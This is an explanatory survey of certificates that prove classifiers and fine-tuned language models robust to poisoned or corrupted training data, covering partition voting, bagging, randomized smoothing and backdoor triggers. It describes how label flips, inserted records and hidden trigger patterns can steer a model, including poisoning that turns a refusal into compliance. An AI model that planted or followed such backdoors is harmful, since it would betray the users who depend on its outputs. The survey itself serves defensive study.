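# Certifying machine-learning systems against corrupted and scarce training data

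## What a robustness certificate for training data says

A supervised machine-learning model learns from records. Each record pairs features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the measurements in a patient's file, with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Wrong records can change the model, which can change its answers. A certificate is a proven statement that a prediction or an accuracy figure holds for every fault of a stated kind and size in the training data. Most certificates concern classifiers, models that pick one label from a fixed list.

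A very small fault in the training data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) computed a worst-case change of one label in the Karate Club network, a small standard data set of ties between members of a club. The change cut the accuracy of a common graph neural network by 50%. The club has only a few dozen members, so a single label matters far more there than in a collection of 60,000 images. But larger data sets are also vulnerable. The same paper cites earlier work which found that 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used data sets gathered from the web.

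### What can be wrong with the records

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change a model's behaviour. Its simplest form is the label flip, which changes a training record's label but not its features. An adversary may also alter features, insert records or delete them. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define separate classes of adversary who can replace, relabel, add or remove up to a fixed number of records. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, distinguish bounded changes to features, where a pixel or a measurement moves only a little from its original value, from arbitrary substitution, where a record can become anything.

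Other faults can occur without an adversary. Label noise means wrong labels that arise from error, and analysts usually describe it by a rate, such as 5% of labels. Missing values are easier to locate than wrong ones because the field is blank, so only the value is unknown. A shortage of records cannot be measured by counting wrong records, because a sample may be too small to settle which answer is right even when every record is accurate.

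Random faults differ greatly from faults chosen by an adversary. Random errors can fall anywhere in the data, while the adversary in Gao and colleagues' analysis knows the test case in advance and can aim every permitted change at it. A certificate against that adversary also covers random faults of the same type, up to the same number, but it is based on the worst possible placement of those faults.

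### Threat model, budget and radius

The threat model specifies which changes to the data a certificate covers. The corruption budget is the largest number of training records that the threat model allows to be wrong. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest corruption budget at which a proof shows that the prediction does not change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition of the true radius for label flips: the largest *r* at which a test case gets the same prediction from every model trained on a labelling that differs from the original in at most *r* places. Many methods can prove only a smaller radius, which is still a valid certificate. In this literature, "robustness" means only that a prediction does not change, whereas the European AI Act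 uses the word for resilience to errors and faults of many kinds.

A certified radius is almost meaningless without its threat model, because budgets under different threat models are not directly comparable. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count insertions and deletions, so a label flip counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, they could certify half of the test images against 392 label flips but against only nine insertions or deletions. Part of that gap arises because, if only labels can be wrong, the images are safe to use and the method can learn visual features from all of them.

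*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four limits: how many records may change, how far each record's features may move, how far the labels may move, and how far the test input may move. Rose and Oprea study all the combinations of limits that a prediction survives, because how much an adversary can change under one limit affects how much the prediction can withstand under the others.

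A certification method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything that is true under its threat model. An unsound method is useless for certification. Completeness is desirable but takes a lot of computation. The obvious complete procedure retrains the model for every permitted change, and if up to ten of 1,000 records may be spurious, there are more than 10²³ subsets to try. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) that finding the exact robustness to label changes is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every large input. They compute lower and upper bounds instead. Sosnin and colleagues offer a sound and complete method for models trained by gradient descent, but they demonstrate it on small linear models, and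 each guarantee holds for one random seed and one order of the training data.

When an incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may still be robust. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, make this explicit by using three possible outcomes, "certified", "falsified" and "unknown". On CIFAR-10, with up to 150 poisoned records, their method certified or falsified every test case. Two earlier methods, which could only certify, certified 36% and 10% of them.

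### Five neighbours and one flipped label

The *k*-nearest-neighbours method classifies a new case by finding the *k* most similar training records and taking the most common label among them. Suppose a clinic uses it with *k* = 5 to sort scans into benign and malignant. For one patient's scan, four of the five nearest records are labelled benign and one is labelled malignant, so the prediction is benign.

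Flipping one of the benign labels makes the vote 3 to 2, still benign. Flipping a second makes it 2 to 3, which reverses the prediction. Flipping the only malignant label just widens the margin. No single flip changes the prediction, but some pairs of flips do, so the certified radius is one flip, which here is also the true radius.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove the general rule. If the winning label has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the prediction survives any ⌈(*a* − *b* + *t*)/2⌉ − 1 poisoned records. The brackets mean rounding up, and *t* is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner and 0 otherwise. With 4 votes against 1, the prediction survives one poisoned record whichever label the tie-breaking rule favours. The rule covers inserted, deleted and altered records as well as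 flipped labels, since each can change at most one of the five votes. Levine and Feizi apply much the same counting to votes among models trained on separate parts of the data.

Practitioners often set *k* by trying many values on the training data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Li and colleagues show how a poisoned record that is nowhere near the test case can then change the prediction by shifting *k* from 3 to 5. The radius of one flip holds if the clinic fixed *k* at five in advance, but if it tuned *k* on the same records, a certificate that ignores the tuning is unsound.

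In the same example, an adversary can reverse a clean vote of 4 to 1 by flipping two labels, but random errors rarely reverse it. If each label flips independently with a probability of 5%, the vote reverses about 1.3% of the time. In a training set of 1,000 records, a 5% error rate produces about 50 wrong labels, fifty times the certified radius, and the prediction still nearly always stays the same.

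### The data as received

Mohgaonkar and colleagues measure the radius from the clean data and ask how many labels an adversary would have to change. In practice the clinic does not have the clean data, so it computes the radius from the records it received.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that every data set within one flip of the received data yields "benign". If the clean data lie within one flip of the received data, training on them would also have yielded "benign". Levine and Feizi's theorem can be reversed in the same way because their distance between two training sets is the same in either direction. Under some threat models, the direction matters. If an adversary can only insert records, for example, getting back to the clean data means deleting records, so the certificate has to cover deletions. Li and colleagues' definition covers them by requiring the prediction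 to stay the same when any group of records up to the budget is removed from the received data.

For the patient above, if the received vote is 4 to 1 and at most one label is wrong, the clean vote was 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, and "benign" wins each time. If two labels are wrong, the clean vote could have been 2 to 3, and "benign" would lose. The calculation cannot determine how many labels are wrong, so someone has to assume the budget. Li and colleagues, for example, describe a model trainer who is confident that the number of poisoned records has a known upper limit.

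### A stable prediction can be wrong

Even if the assumption about the budget is true, the patient may still have a malignant tumour. The certificate establishes only that clean data would have given the same prediction, and models trained on clean data make mistakes. For example, all five neighbouring records could have the right label and her case could be unlike them.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the example of a learner that answers "negative" to everything, whatever its training data. No corruption can change its predictions, so it earns a certificate for any budget, yet it is wrong about every positive case. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about certificates for altered test inputs, which a constant classifier also earns on every input. They worry that users who hear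 the word "guarantee" will skip other security measures. That worry also applies to training-data certificates, since a learner can earn one and still be wrong.

Proving that a prediction is correct requires a further assumption. Balcan and colleagues assume that the true rule belongs to a known class, such as all straight-line boundaries between two groups, and that the clean labels follow it exactly. If an adversary has corrupted at most 1% of the records, the true rule disagrees with at most 1% of the received data. It must therefore be among the rules in the class that disagree with at most 1% of that data. Wherever all of these rules give the same label, that label is correct. Elsewhere, the learner should not certify a prediction. The assumption about the class is the weak point, because it is hard to see how the clinic could know that a straight line separates benign scans from malignant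 ones.

### One prediction or average accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test cases that are classified correctly and proven to stay so at a given corruption budget. If a model gets 90 of 100 test scans right, and 70 of those 90 predictions have a radius of at least one flip, its certified accuracy is 90% at a budget of zero and 70% at a budget of one flip.

Certified accuracy is often too pessimistic when each test case is certified separately. Levine and Feizi assume that the attacker can use the full budget to corrupt the training set differently for each test case, but a real attacker has to choose one corrupted training set for all of them. Jia and colleagues describe two test cases where an attacker can cause an error on either one but not both. Certifying them separately gives a certified accuracy of zero, while certifying them jointly gives one half. Sabanayagam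 and colleagues compute these joint certificates, which they call collective certificates, for entire test sets.

Another family of guarantees, with roots in learning theory and robust statistics, covers only average accuracy. Under the typical guarantee, as Levine and Feizi describe it, the trained model will with high probability reach a certain average accuracy on new data, provided that the clean training data and the new data come from the same distribution. That may be enough for the operator of a spam filter, who cares about the total number of errors, but it is little use to the patient because it does not apply to any particular scan.

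The condition that the training data and the data met in use share a distribution often fails. This failure is called distribution shift, and it can occur even when every training record is accurate. One measure of its size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If patients over 70 account for 30% of the training scans and 50% of the scans in use, the total variation distance is at least 0.2.

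### Proof, experiment and records of process

A certificate rests on a proof that covers every fault in the threat model, including faults nobody has thought to test. The usual alternative is an experiment in which an engineer flips some labels or runs a known attack, retrains the model and measures the effect. Experiments work on models far too large for current proofs, and they measure typical damage, which a worst-case proof does not. They can also disprove robustness, since one set of faults that changes a prediction shows that the prediction was not robust to faults of that size. When Li and colleagues' tool shows that a prediction is not robust, it returns the offending records as evidence.

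An experiment that finds no successful attack is much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester flips ten labels at random in the clinic's 1,000 records and repeats the test many times. The vote of 4 to 1 would reverse roughly once in 2,000 trials, so the tester might well report that the prediction withstands ten flips, even though two well-chosen flips would reverse it. Deliberate attacks search better than random flips do, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that several defences that relied on such tests failed once attackers adapted to them. Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new defence is followed by a new attack.

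A record of good process documents where the data came from, who labelled them, who could edit them and which checks took place. Unlike a certificate, it proves nothing about any prediction, but it can support the certificate's assumption that the number of wrong records is within the budget. A radius of one flip is more reassuring at a clinic where two radiologists read every training scan independently than at one that bought its labels in bulk. Even fully and honestly documented checks can miss errors, so the record makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

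## Splitting the training data and taking a vote

The vote among five neighbours has a short proof because one bad record can change only one vote. Neural networks have no such limit, since every training record helps to set every weight. Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, creates a limit by training many networks, called base models, on separate parts of the data and taking a vote among their predictions. The proof does not depend on how the base models work inside, so almost any kind of model can be used.

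### From a hash to a certified radius

The method starts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each record into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. They divide the sum by *k*, the number of parts they want, and the remainder determines which part the record goes into. They then train one base model on each part, using only the records in that part. To classify a new image, they have each base model vote for one class and choose the class with the most votes. If classes tie, they choose the one that comes first in the list of classes.

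The part a record goes into must depend only on that record. If an engineer assigned records to the parts in turn, in order of arrival, one extra record at the start of the file would move every later record into a different part, and all the base models could change. With the hash, the extra record goes into one part and the other parts don't change.

An inserted or deleted record can therefore change only one base model and one vote. In the worst case the vote moves from the winner to its closest rival, which cuts the lead by two. Theorem 1 in the paper turns this into a certified radius:

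ρ = ⌊(*a* − *m*)/2⌋

Here *a* is the winner's number of votes, and the brackets mean rounding down. *m* is the largest vote count among the other classes, after adding 1 to the count of any class that comes before the winner in the list and so would win a tie. Every training set within ρ insertions and deletions of the original gives the same prediction.

Suppose that 50 base models classify a photograph, with 34 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and four for "deer". Ties go to the class listed first, and "cat" is listed before the other two. The radius is (34 − 12)/2 = 11. If 11 votes switch from "cat" to "dog", the count is 23 to 23 and "cat" wins the tie, but a twelfth switch makes it 22 to 24 and "dog" wins. If the runner-up were "bird", which is listed before "cat", the radius would be ten, because "bird" would win a tie.

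An altered record counts as two changes because its new pixel sum may put it in a different part. One part then loses a record and another gains one, so two votes can change. A radius of 11 therefore covers only five altered records. It covers 11 flipped labels, because the pixel sum doesn't depend on the label, so a record with a flipped label stays in its part and can change only one vote.

### Keeping the base models separate

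The proof assumes that a part with no changed records always produces the same base model. Ordinary neural-network training breaks this assumption because it starts from random weights and takes the records in random order. Levine and Feizi sort the records within each part and fix the random seed before training. The certificate then holds with certainty, whereas certificates from random subsampling have a small probability of being wrong.

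Any quantity that engineers compute from the pooled data can also break the proof. For example, image networks usually rescale their inputs by the average brightness and contrast of the training set. Levine and Feizi noticed that the code they had adopted took these averages from the full training set even when it trained on a small subset. This was a minor slip in the code's original use, which involved no certificate, but here it would have let one bad record influence all the votes, so they changed the code to compute the averages within each part. Tuning the training settings on the pooled records would cause a similar problem.

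### What the split costs in accuracy

With *k* parts, each base model learns from only about 1/*k* of the data. With 50 parts, a base model for CIFAR-10 gets about 1,000 images and is right 56% of the time on average, and the vote raises this to 70%. With 250 parts, the base models are right 35% of the time and the vote is right 56% of the time. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images, even with no corrupted data.

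Using few parts also limits the certificate, because even a unanimous vote cannot have a radius above *k*/2. A larger *k* therefore raises the largest fault the certificate could cover but lowers accuracy. The table gives the settings that let Levine and Feizi certify half of the test images at the largest budget.

| Data set | Faults covered | Parts | Budget at which half the test images stay certified | Accuracy on clean data |
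|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |
| German traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | Label flips | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

The budgets for insertions and deletions are only 0.8% of the 60,000 training images for MNIST, 0.05% of the 39,209 traffic-sign images and 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images. The traffic-sign result is somewhat better than it looks, because an attacker who concentrates on one class has to corrupt a larger share of it than in CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign images fall into 43 classes that average fewer than 1,000 images each, while each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

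MNIST does best because a model can learn something about digits from very few examples. With 3,000 parts, each base model trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, yet the vote was right on 93% of the test images. The Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes that, in general, the fewer records a task requires, the more bad ones a learner can tolerate. Each network took roughly 16 seconds to train on one graphics processor (GPU), so all 3,000 took about 13 hours, though engineers can train them in parallel.

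### When only the labels can be wrong

To defend against label flips, Levine and Feizi first train one network on all the images without their labels. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, each base model is a linear classifier on top of this network's features, and it uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, these classifiers learned from about 50 labels each and were right on 76% of CIFAR-10 test images. Networks trained from scratch on about 50 labelled images each were right on 23%.

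This variant sorts the images by their pixel values instead of hashing them, then assigns them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts equal in size. The certificate holds against an adversary who can only flip labels, because labels don't affect the order. A single inserted image could change the order, and the certificate would then no longer hold.

With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, the predictions for half of the test images withstood 25 label flips, and with 250 parts they withstood 124. These figures are at or just below the maximum of *k*/2 for *k* parts, so the number of voters, not the quality of their votes, limited the radius.

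Levine and Feizi took this to an extreme by giving each label its own part in a task that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. A clustering step divided the images into two groups without using labels, and each label then counted as one vote on which group was which digit. Accuracy was 95.5%, and no correct prediction would change if up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels were flipped. Few tasks suit this method, because the images have to fall into the right groups without the help of labels.

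### More robustness from the same data

The radius formula assumes that every bad record reduces the winner's lead by two votes. The reduction is often smaller, because the affected model may already have been voting for another class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses this fact by letting the base models' training sets overlap. The method splits the data into *kd* small buckets and copies each bucket into *d* of *kd* training sets. Each base model still learns from about 1/*k* of the data, and a bad record still reaches 1/*k* of the base models.

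The gain comes from knowing which models share a bucket. Suppose that *d* is 16 and that, of the 16 models trained on one bucket, 11 vote "cat", four "dog" and one "deer". At worst, a bad record in that bucket makes all 16 vote "dog". "Cat" then loses 11 votes and "dog" gains 12, so the lead of "cat" over "dog" shrinks by 23. If we assumed instead that each of the 16 models could reduce the lead by two votes, the loss would be 32. The certificate adds up the losses for the most damaging buckets and checks whether "cat" still leads.

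With 50 parts and *d* = 32 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a budget of ten rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and accuracy on clean data barely changed. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on the traffic signs. For the CIFAR-10 result, Wang and colleagues had to train 1,600 networks instead of 50, yet the certified radius grew for 38% of the test images by little more than one record on average.

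Wang and colleagues also measured how much certifying each test image separately lowers certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 50 ordinary parts and a budget of one change, certified accuracy was 67.9% with separate certificates and 68.8% with a joint one. They did not measure the gap at larger budgets.

Another improvement takes less computation because it changes only how the votes are counted. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes. Each base model scores every class, and in the second round it votes for whichever finalist it scored higher. In the photograph example, the four "deer" models did not affect the margin between "cat" and "dog". If all four score "cat" above "dog", the second round is 38 to 12, and the radius rises from 11 to 13, as long as an attacker can't change the result more easily by using another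 class.

Another class may well give the attacker an easier route. Suppose that all 12 "dog" models score "deer" above "cat". An attacker who moves ten votes from "cat" to "deer" leaves 24 for "cat", 14 for "deer" and 12 for "dog". "Deer" then reaches the second round and wins it by 26 to 24, so the radius is at most nine, lower than under the simple vote. Rezaei and colleagues therefore calculate how many changes to the training data each route to a different winner requires, including routes that eliminate the original winner in the first round, and certify against the route that requires the fewest.

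On balance the run-off helps, raising certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST and about three on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, with no extra training. At small budgets it sometimes lowered certified accuracy slightly, because the second round also counts models that classify the image poorly. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training the models for the run-off took about three GPU hours, against 47 for overlapping training sets with *d* = 16. At larger budgets the run-off often certified more images as well.

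Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several networks on each part, with different random seeds, and averaging their scores before the vote. With 32 networks per part and a run-off, 51.8% of CIFAR-10 test images stayed certified at a budget of 18, twice the budget at which Levine and Feizi had certified half the images. On the traffic signs, 58.4% stayed certified at a budget of 20. The run-off accounts for less than four percentage points of each figure. Oddly, using 16 networks per part instead of 32 lowers the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.4% but makes almost no difference on the traffic signs. It would be worth reproducing the CIFAR-10 result before relying on it.

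### Whether more parts give more robustness

All of these methods assume that one bad record is enough to turn a base model's vote to any class. That may be close to the truth for a model trained on 20 images, but one wrong label is unlikely to change the vote of a model trained on 5,000. For label flips, EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues presented in April 2026, replaces this assumption by calculating how many labels in each base model's part of the data an attacker would have to flip to turn its vote to each class. It then searches for the combination of votes that changes the overall winner with the fewest flips.

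In the photograph example, an attacker has to move 12 votes from "cat" to "dog". If changing each base model's vote takes at least three flips, the attack requires at least 36, and the radius rises from 11 to 35.

The hard part is counting the flips for each base model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do it for idealised networks of infinite width, whose training has an exact mathematical description. The version of their method that is easiest to follow uses strong regularisation, a training setting that limits the influence of any single record. The network's score for a test image is then a sum of the training labels, each weighted by how similar its image is to the test image. This resembles the neighbours' vote, except that some votes count more than others. With two classes, the smallest successful attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current answer, largest first, until the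 answer changes. No smaller set of flips can work, because no other set of the same size contributes more. With more classes, the method computes upper and lower bounds on the number of flips, which were nearly equal in the experiments.

The results suggest that a robust vote doesn't need very many voters. On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised base models, half of the correctly classified images withstood 219 flips with ten parts but only 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST the figures were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single network trained without splitting the data kept some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 1,000 flips, whereas the older certificate for 1,000 parts cannot exceed 500 flips, whatever base models are used.

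But the pattern depends on the base model. With weak regularisation, a few flips can change a base model's prediction even when it was trained on a large part of the data, so more parts still gave more robustness. Levine and Feizi's figure of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 parts, is also well above 219, although it covers half of all test images rather than half of those classified correctly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have therefore shown that heavy splitting can waste the robustness of a good base model, but not that a few parts beat many in general.

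The infinite-width calculation is only approximate for networks of ordinary width, though the error shrinks as the network widens. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also ran EnsembleCert on ordinary finite networks, using looser bounds on each base model, but this took so much computation that they could use only small numbers of parts. EnsembleCert's own calculation takes between five seconds and two minutes per CIFAR-10 image, depending on the number of parts, while the older certificate only requires counting votes. The experiments covered only label flips, so the assumption of one record per vote still stands for inserted and deleted records.

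### Votes on generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. A certificate for the fifth token is therefore useless if an attacker can change the second. Many changes to a text are also harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two guarantees. Stability means that no corruption within the budget can change the text. Validity means that no corruption within the budget can produce a particular harmful text, though the wording may change in other ways.

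Suppose 20 models, each fine-tuned on a separate part of the data, vote on the first word of the reply to a dangerous request. "Sorry" gets 12 votes, "I" gets eight and "Sure" gets none. Three changed votes are enough to put "I" ahead, so the first word is stable up to a budget of two. But "I" may also begin a refusal. "Sure" has to overtake both words to win, which requires at least eight changed votes. Taking six from "Sorry" and two from "I", for example, gives "Sure" eight votes and leaves the others with six each. If ties go against "Sure", validity therefore holds up to a budget of seven. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm performs this calculation for any target word, always taking votes from whichever rivals are ahead.

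To certify a longer passage, the models vote on each token in turn, and the passage's radius is the smallest radius of any of its tokens. All the models have to finish one token before any can start on the next. It is faster to have each model write a whole phrase and then vote on the phrases, but models that agree on the content often word it differently, which splits the vote and shrinks the radius.

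The largest experiment tested tool calls, in which a language model picks an outside program to run. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, the certificate guaranteed that up to about 249 changes to the training data, or 0.5% of it, could not switch the vote to another valid tool call. This is close to the maximum possible with 500 models voting. The certificate does not guarantee that the call is correct, and the vote picked the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

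Running 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all at once on enough hardware would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share most of the computation and made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

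Guarantees were much weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 parts and used it to train three models of one to four billion parameters to give safer replies. With run-off voting, the provably unchanged opening of a reply averaged about eight tokens (roughly six words) at a budget of one, and about one token at a budget of nine.

The validity certificate covered more tokens, ruling out a known unsafe reply for an average of 20 to 25 tokens at a budget of one and eight to nine at a budget of nine. When Ghitu and Wicker certified 100 prompts jointly, the average stayed at 21 tokens or more even at a budget of nine. A joint certificate gives the number of prompts for which the guarantee holds but does not identify them. Validity also applies only to the exact wording that someone has listed as harmful, so an attacker could aim for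 a paraphrase.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 20 models started from the same pretrained model, so a fault in the pretraining data would affect every vote. The proof does not account for such faults.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a known attack that corrupted 10% of the preference data, far more than 20 voters could be certified to withstand. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models, depending on the model and the target, but at most 6% of the time against the vote.

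## Certificates from random subsampling and noise

A partition vote confines each bad record to one part of the data, while another family of certificates relies on randomness. An engineer randomises the training data, trains a model on the result, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If the randomisation usually leaves out or blurs the bad records, most of the models predict what they would have predicted if trained on clean data.

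This technique, randomised smoothing, began as a defence against altered test inputs. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that the proof also holds when the input is a whole training set and the procedure is to train a model on it and then classify a case.

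### Bagging

The simplest way to randomise training is to leave out most of the data. In bagging, each model learns from *k* records drawn at random, with replacement, from the *n* in the training set. The vote share of a class is the probability that a model trained on such a sample chooses it, and the ensemble predicts the class with the largest share.

Suppose an adversary alters *r* of the *n* records. One draw misses them all with probability 1 − *r*/*n*, so a sample of *k* draws misses them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*. Call the remainder *d*:

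*d* = 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*

If we draw the same positions from the clean file and the corrupted one, the two samples are identical whenever the draws miss the altered positions, and so are the resulting votes. Only a share *d* of the votes can change. At worst they all move from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction holds if the gap between the top two vote shares is more than 2*d*.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 20 of them are altered and each sample contains 500, *d* is about 0.18, so the gap must exceed about 0.36. A photograph is safe with 70% of the vote for "cat" and 20% for "dog", but not with 55% for "cat" and 30% for "dog".

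*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves this bound for every kind of base model. It also proves that the bound for altered records can't be improved without assumptions about how the models learn. For example, a contrived learner could vote "cat" on every clean sample that contains one of the 20 positions and "dog" once the adversary alters them, which would shrink the gap by exactly 2*d*.

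Narrower threat models allow better bounds. If the adversary can only delete records, the samples that contained them disappear, but no new samples are added that could vote for "dog", so the gap only has to exceed *d*, or 0.18. If the adversary can only insert records, the gap has to exceed (1 + *r*/*n*)^*k* − 1, which is about 0.22. If the adversary can mix all three faults, up to 20 in total, the gap must again exceed 0.36.

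The sample size involves the same trade-off as the number of parts in a partition. Even a unanimous vote has a gap of only 1, so *d* must stay below one half. With samples of 500 from CIFAR-10, the certificate can therefore cover at most 69 altered images. With samples of 30 from the 60,000 MNIST images, it could in principle cover 1,370, but each network must learn ten digits from 30 examples.

A partition of CIFAR-10 into 100 parts, also of 500 images each, withstands at most 50 flipped labels, or 25 altered images if a hash of the pixels assigns images to parts. Against a partition, an adversary can corrupt one record in each of 50 parts and so change 50 votes. Random samples overlap, and some contain several bad records, but such a sample still spoils only one vote.

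Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against 100 altered, deleted or inserted records. They trained 1,000 networks, but each used a sample of only 100 images, so the samples together held 100,000 images, less than twice as many as in the training set.

### Estimating the vote shares

Exact vote shares would require a model for each of the *n*^*k* possible samples. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 models, count the votes, and calculate a lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's. They limit each bound's chance of being wrong to one in 100 million so that, with 99.9% confidence, none of the radii for the 10,000 test images is too large.

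This caution reduces the radius. For models trained on samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images, a prediction would withstand 28 altered images if exactly 70% of all possible models voted "cat" and 20% voted "dog". If the same percentages come from 1,000 trained models, the cautious bounds certify only about 18 altered images, and with 10,000 models they certify about 25.

The 99.9% accounts for chance in drawing the samples. The calculation assumes that the adversary can't predict the draws, because someone who knew the random seed could tamper with the records that come up most often. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible samples, which the trained models only estimate.

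*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draws with a fixed, hash-based rule that controls how many samples any one record can influence. It also certifies many predictions jointly, using integer programming (an exact search over yes-or-no choices) to find the largest number that one corrupted training set could change.

### Flipping labels at random

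If the adversary can change only labels, the engineer can keep every record and randomise the labels instead. Rosenfeld and colleagues flip each label with probability *q*. For a task with two classes, where the winner's vote share is *p*, they certify every budget *r* that satisfies

*r* ≤ log(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) log(*q*/(1 − *q*)))

Both logarithms are negative, so the result is positive. The formula comes from a measure of how easily one can tell the noisy versions of two training sets apart. That measure is proportional to the number of labels on which the original sets differ, and it shrinks as *q* approaches one half, where the noisy labels carry no information.

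When *q* is 0.4, a 99% vote share certifies a prediction against 19 flips, but few models learn well when 40% of their labels are wrong. When *q* is 0.1, the same vote share doesn't certify even one flip. Certifying 100 flips at that noise level would require a vote share below about 10⁻¹⁵³ for the losing class, which no feasible number of trained models could establish.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear model fitted by least squares, which needs no repeated training. Its score for a test case is a weighted sum of the training labels, each either 0 or 1, and it predicts class 1 when the sum reaches one half. The weights depend only on the features, so the engineer can calculate them once. Randomly flipping the labels turns the score into a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of one half.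 This bound can be as small as 10⁻¹⁵³ because it is calculated directly, not estimated from samples. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, and computing it takes about as long as an ordinary prediction.

A linear model needs good features that do not depend on the labels under attack. For a task with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues took features from a network trained on other kinds of photograph. A simple attack on an undefended model could reverse more than 99% of its predictions with at most 23 label flips for each test image. Their classifier was provably right on 81.3% of the test images with up to 23 labels flipped.

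This result used *q* = 0.0001, so about five in six of the imagined noisy training sets contain no flipped labels. The certificate works because random noise is extremely unlikely to flip enough labels to reverse the answer. More noise gave worse results on this task.

On CIFAR-10, half of the test images stayed certified for up to 175 flips. Levine and Feizi reached 392 flips with 1,000 parts. A tighter version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound certifies about twice as many flips for a given vote share, but it requires heavy computation in advance.

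### Noise on features and hidden triggers

*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) notes that other types of noise can certify against other faults. Noise on the features works best against an adversary who changes each record only a little, and works badly when whole records are replaced. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a label, so replacing one image can change 785 values, and a certificate against 50 replaced images would have to cover 39,250 changed values. When Jia and colleagues tested such a method on the digits one and seven, its certified accuracy against 50 altered records was zero, while bagging reached 96.95%.

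Small changes matter most in backdoor attacks. The adversary adds a faint pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Later, it adds the trigger to a test image. A certificate against this attack must cover changes to the training data and the test input together.

*RAB* (2020), by Weber, Xu and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to the images. It assumes a limit on the total distance the adversary can move the data. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.5 could mean one pixel changing by 0.5 or 100 pixels each changing by 0.05. If an adversary moves 20 images by 0.5 each, the total distance is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2. RAB trains every model on the full data, so the noise has to mask all 20 changes at once.

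BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022, draws a random sample of the training data, then randomly replaces some of the sample's pixel values and labels. Its threat model limits how many records the adversary can alter and how many values can change in each record and in the test input. This suits triggers that change a few pixels by any amount. Rose and Oprea point out that BagFlip certifies no more than plain bagging when the adversary can change every pixel slightly, because every pixel then counts as changed.

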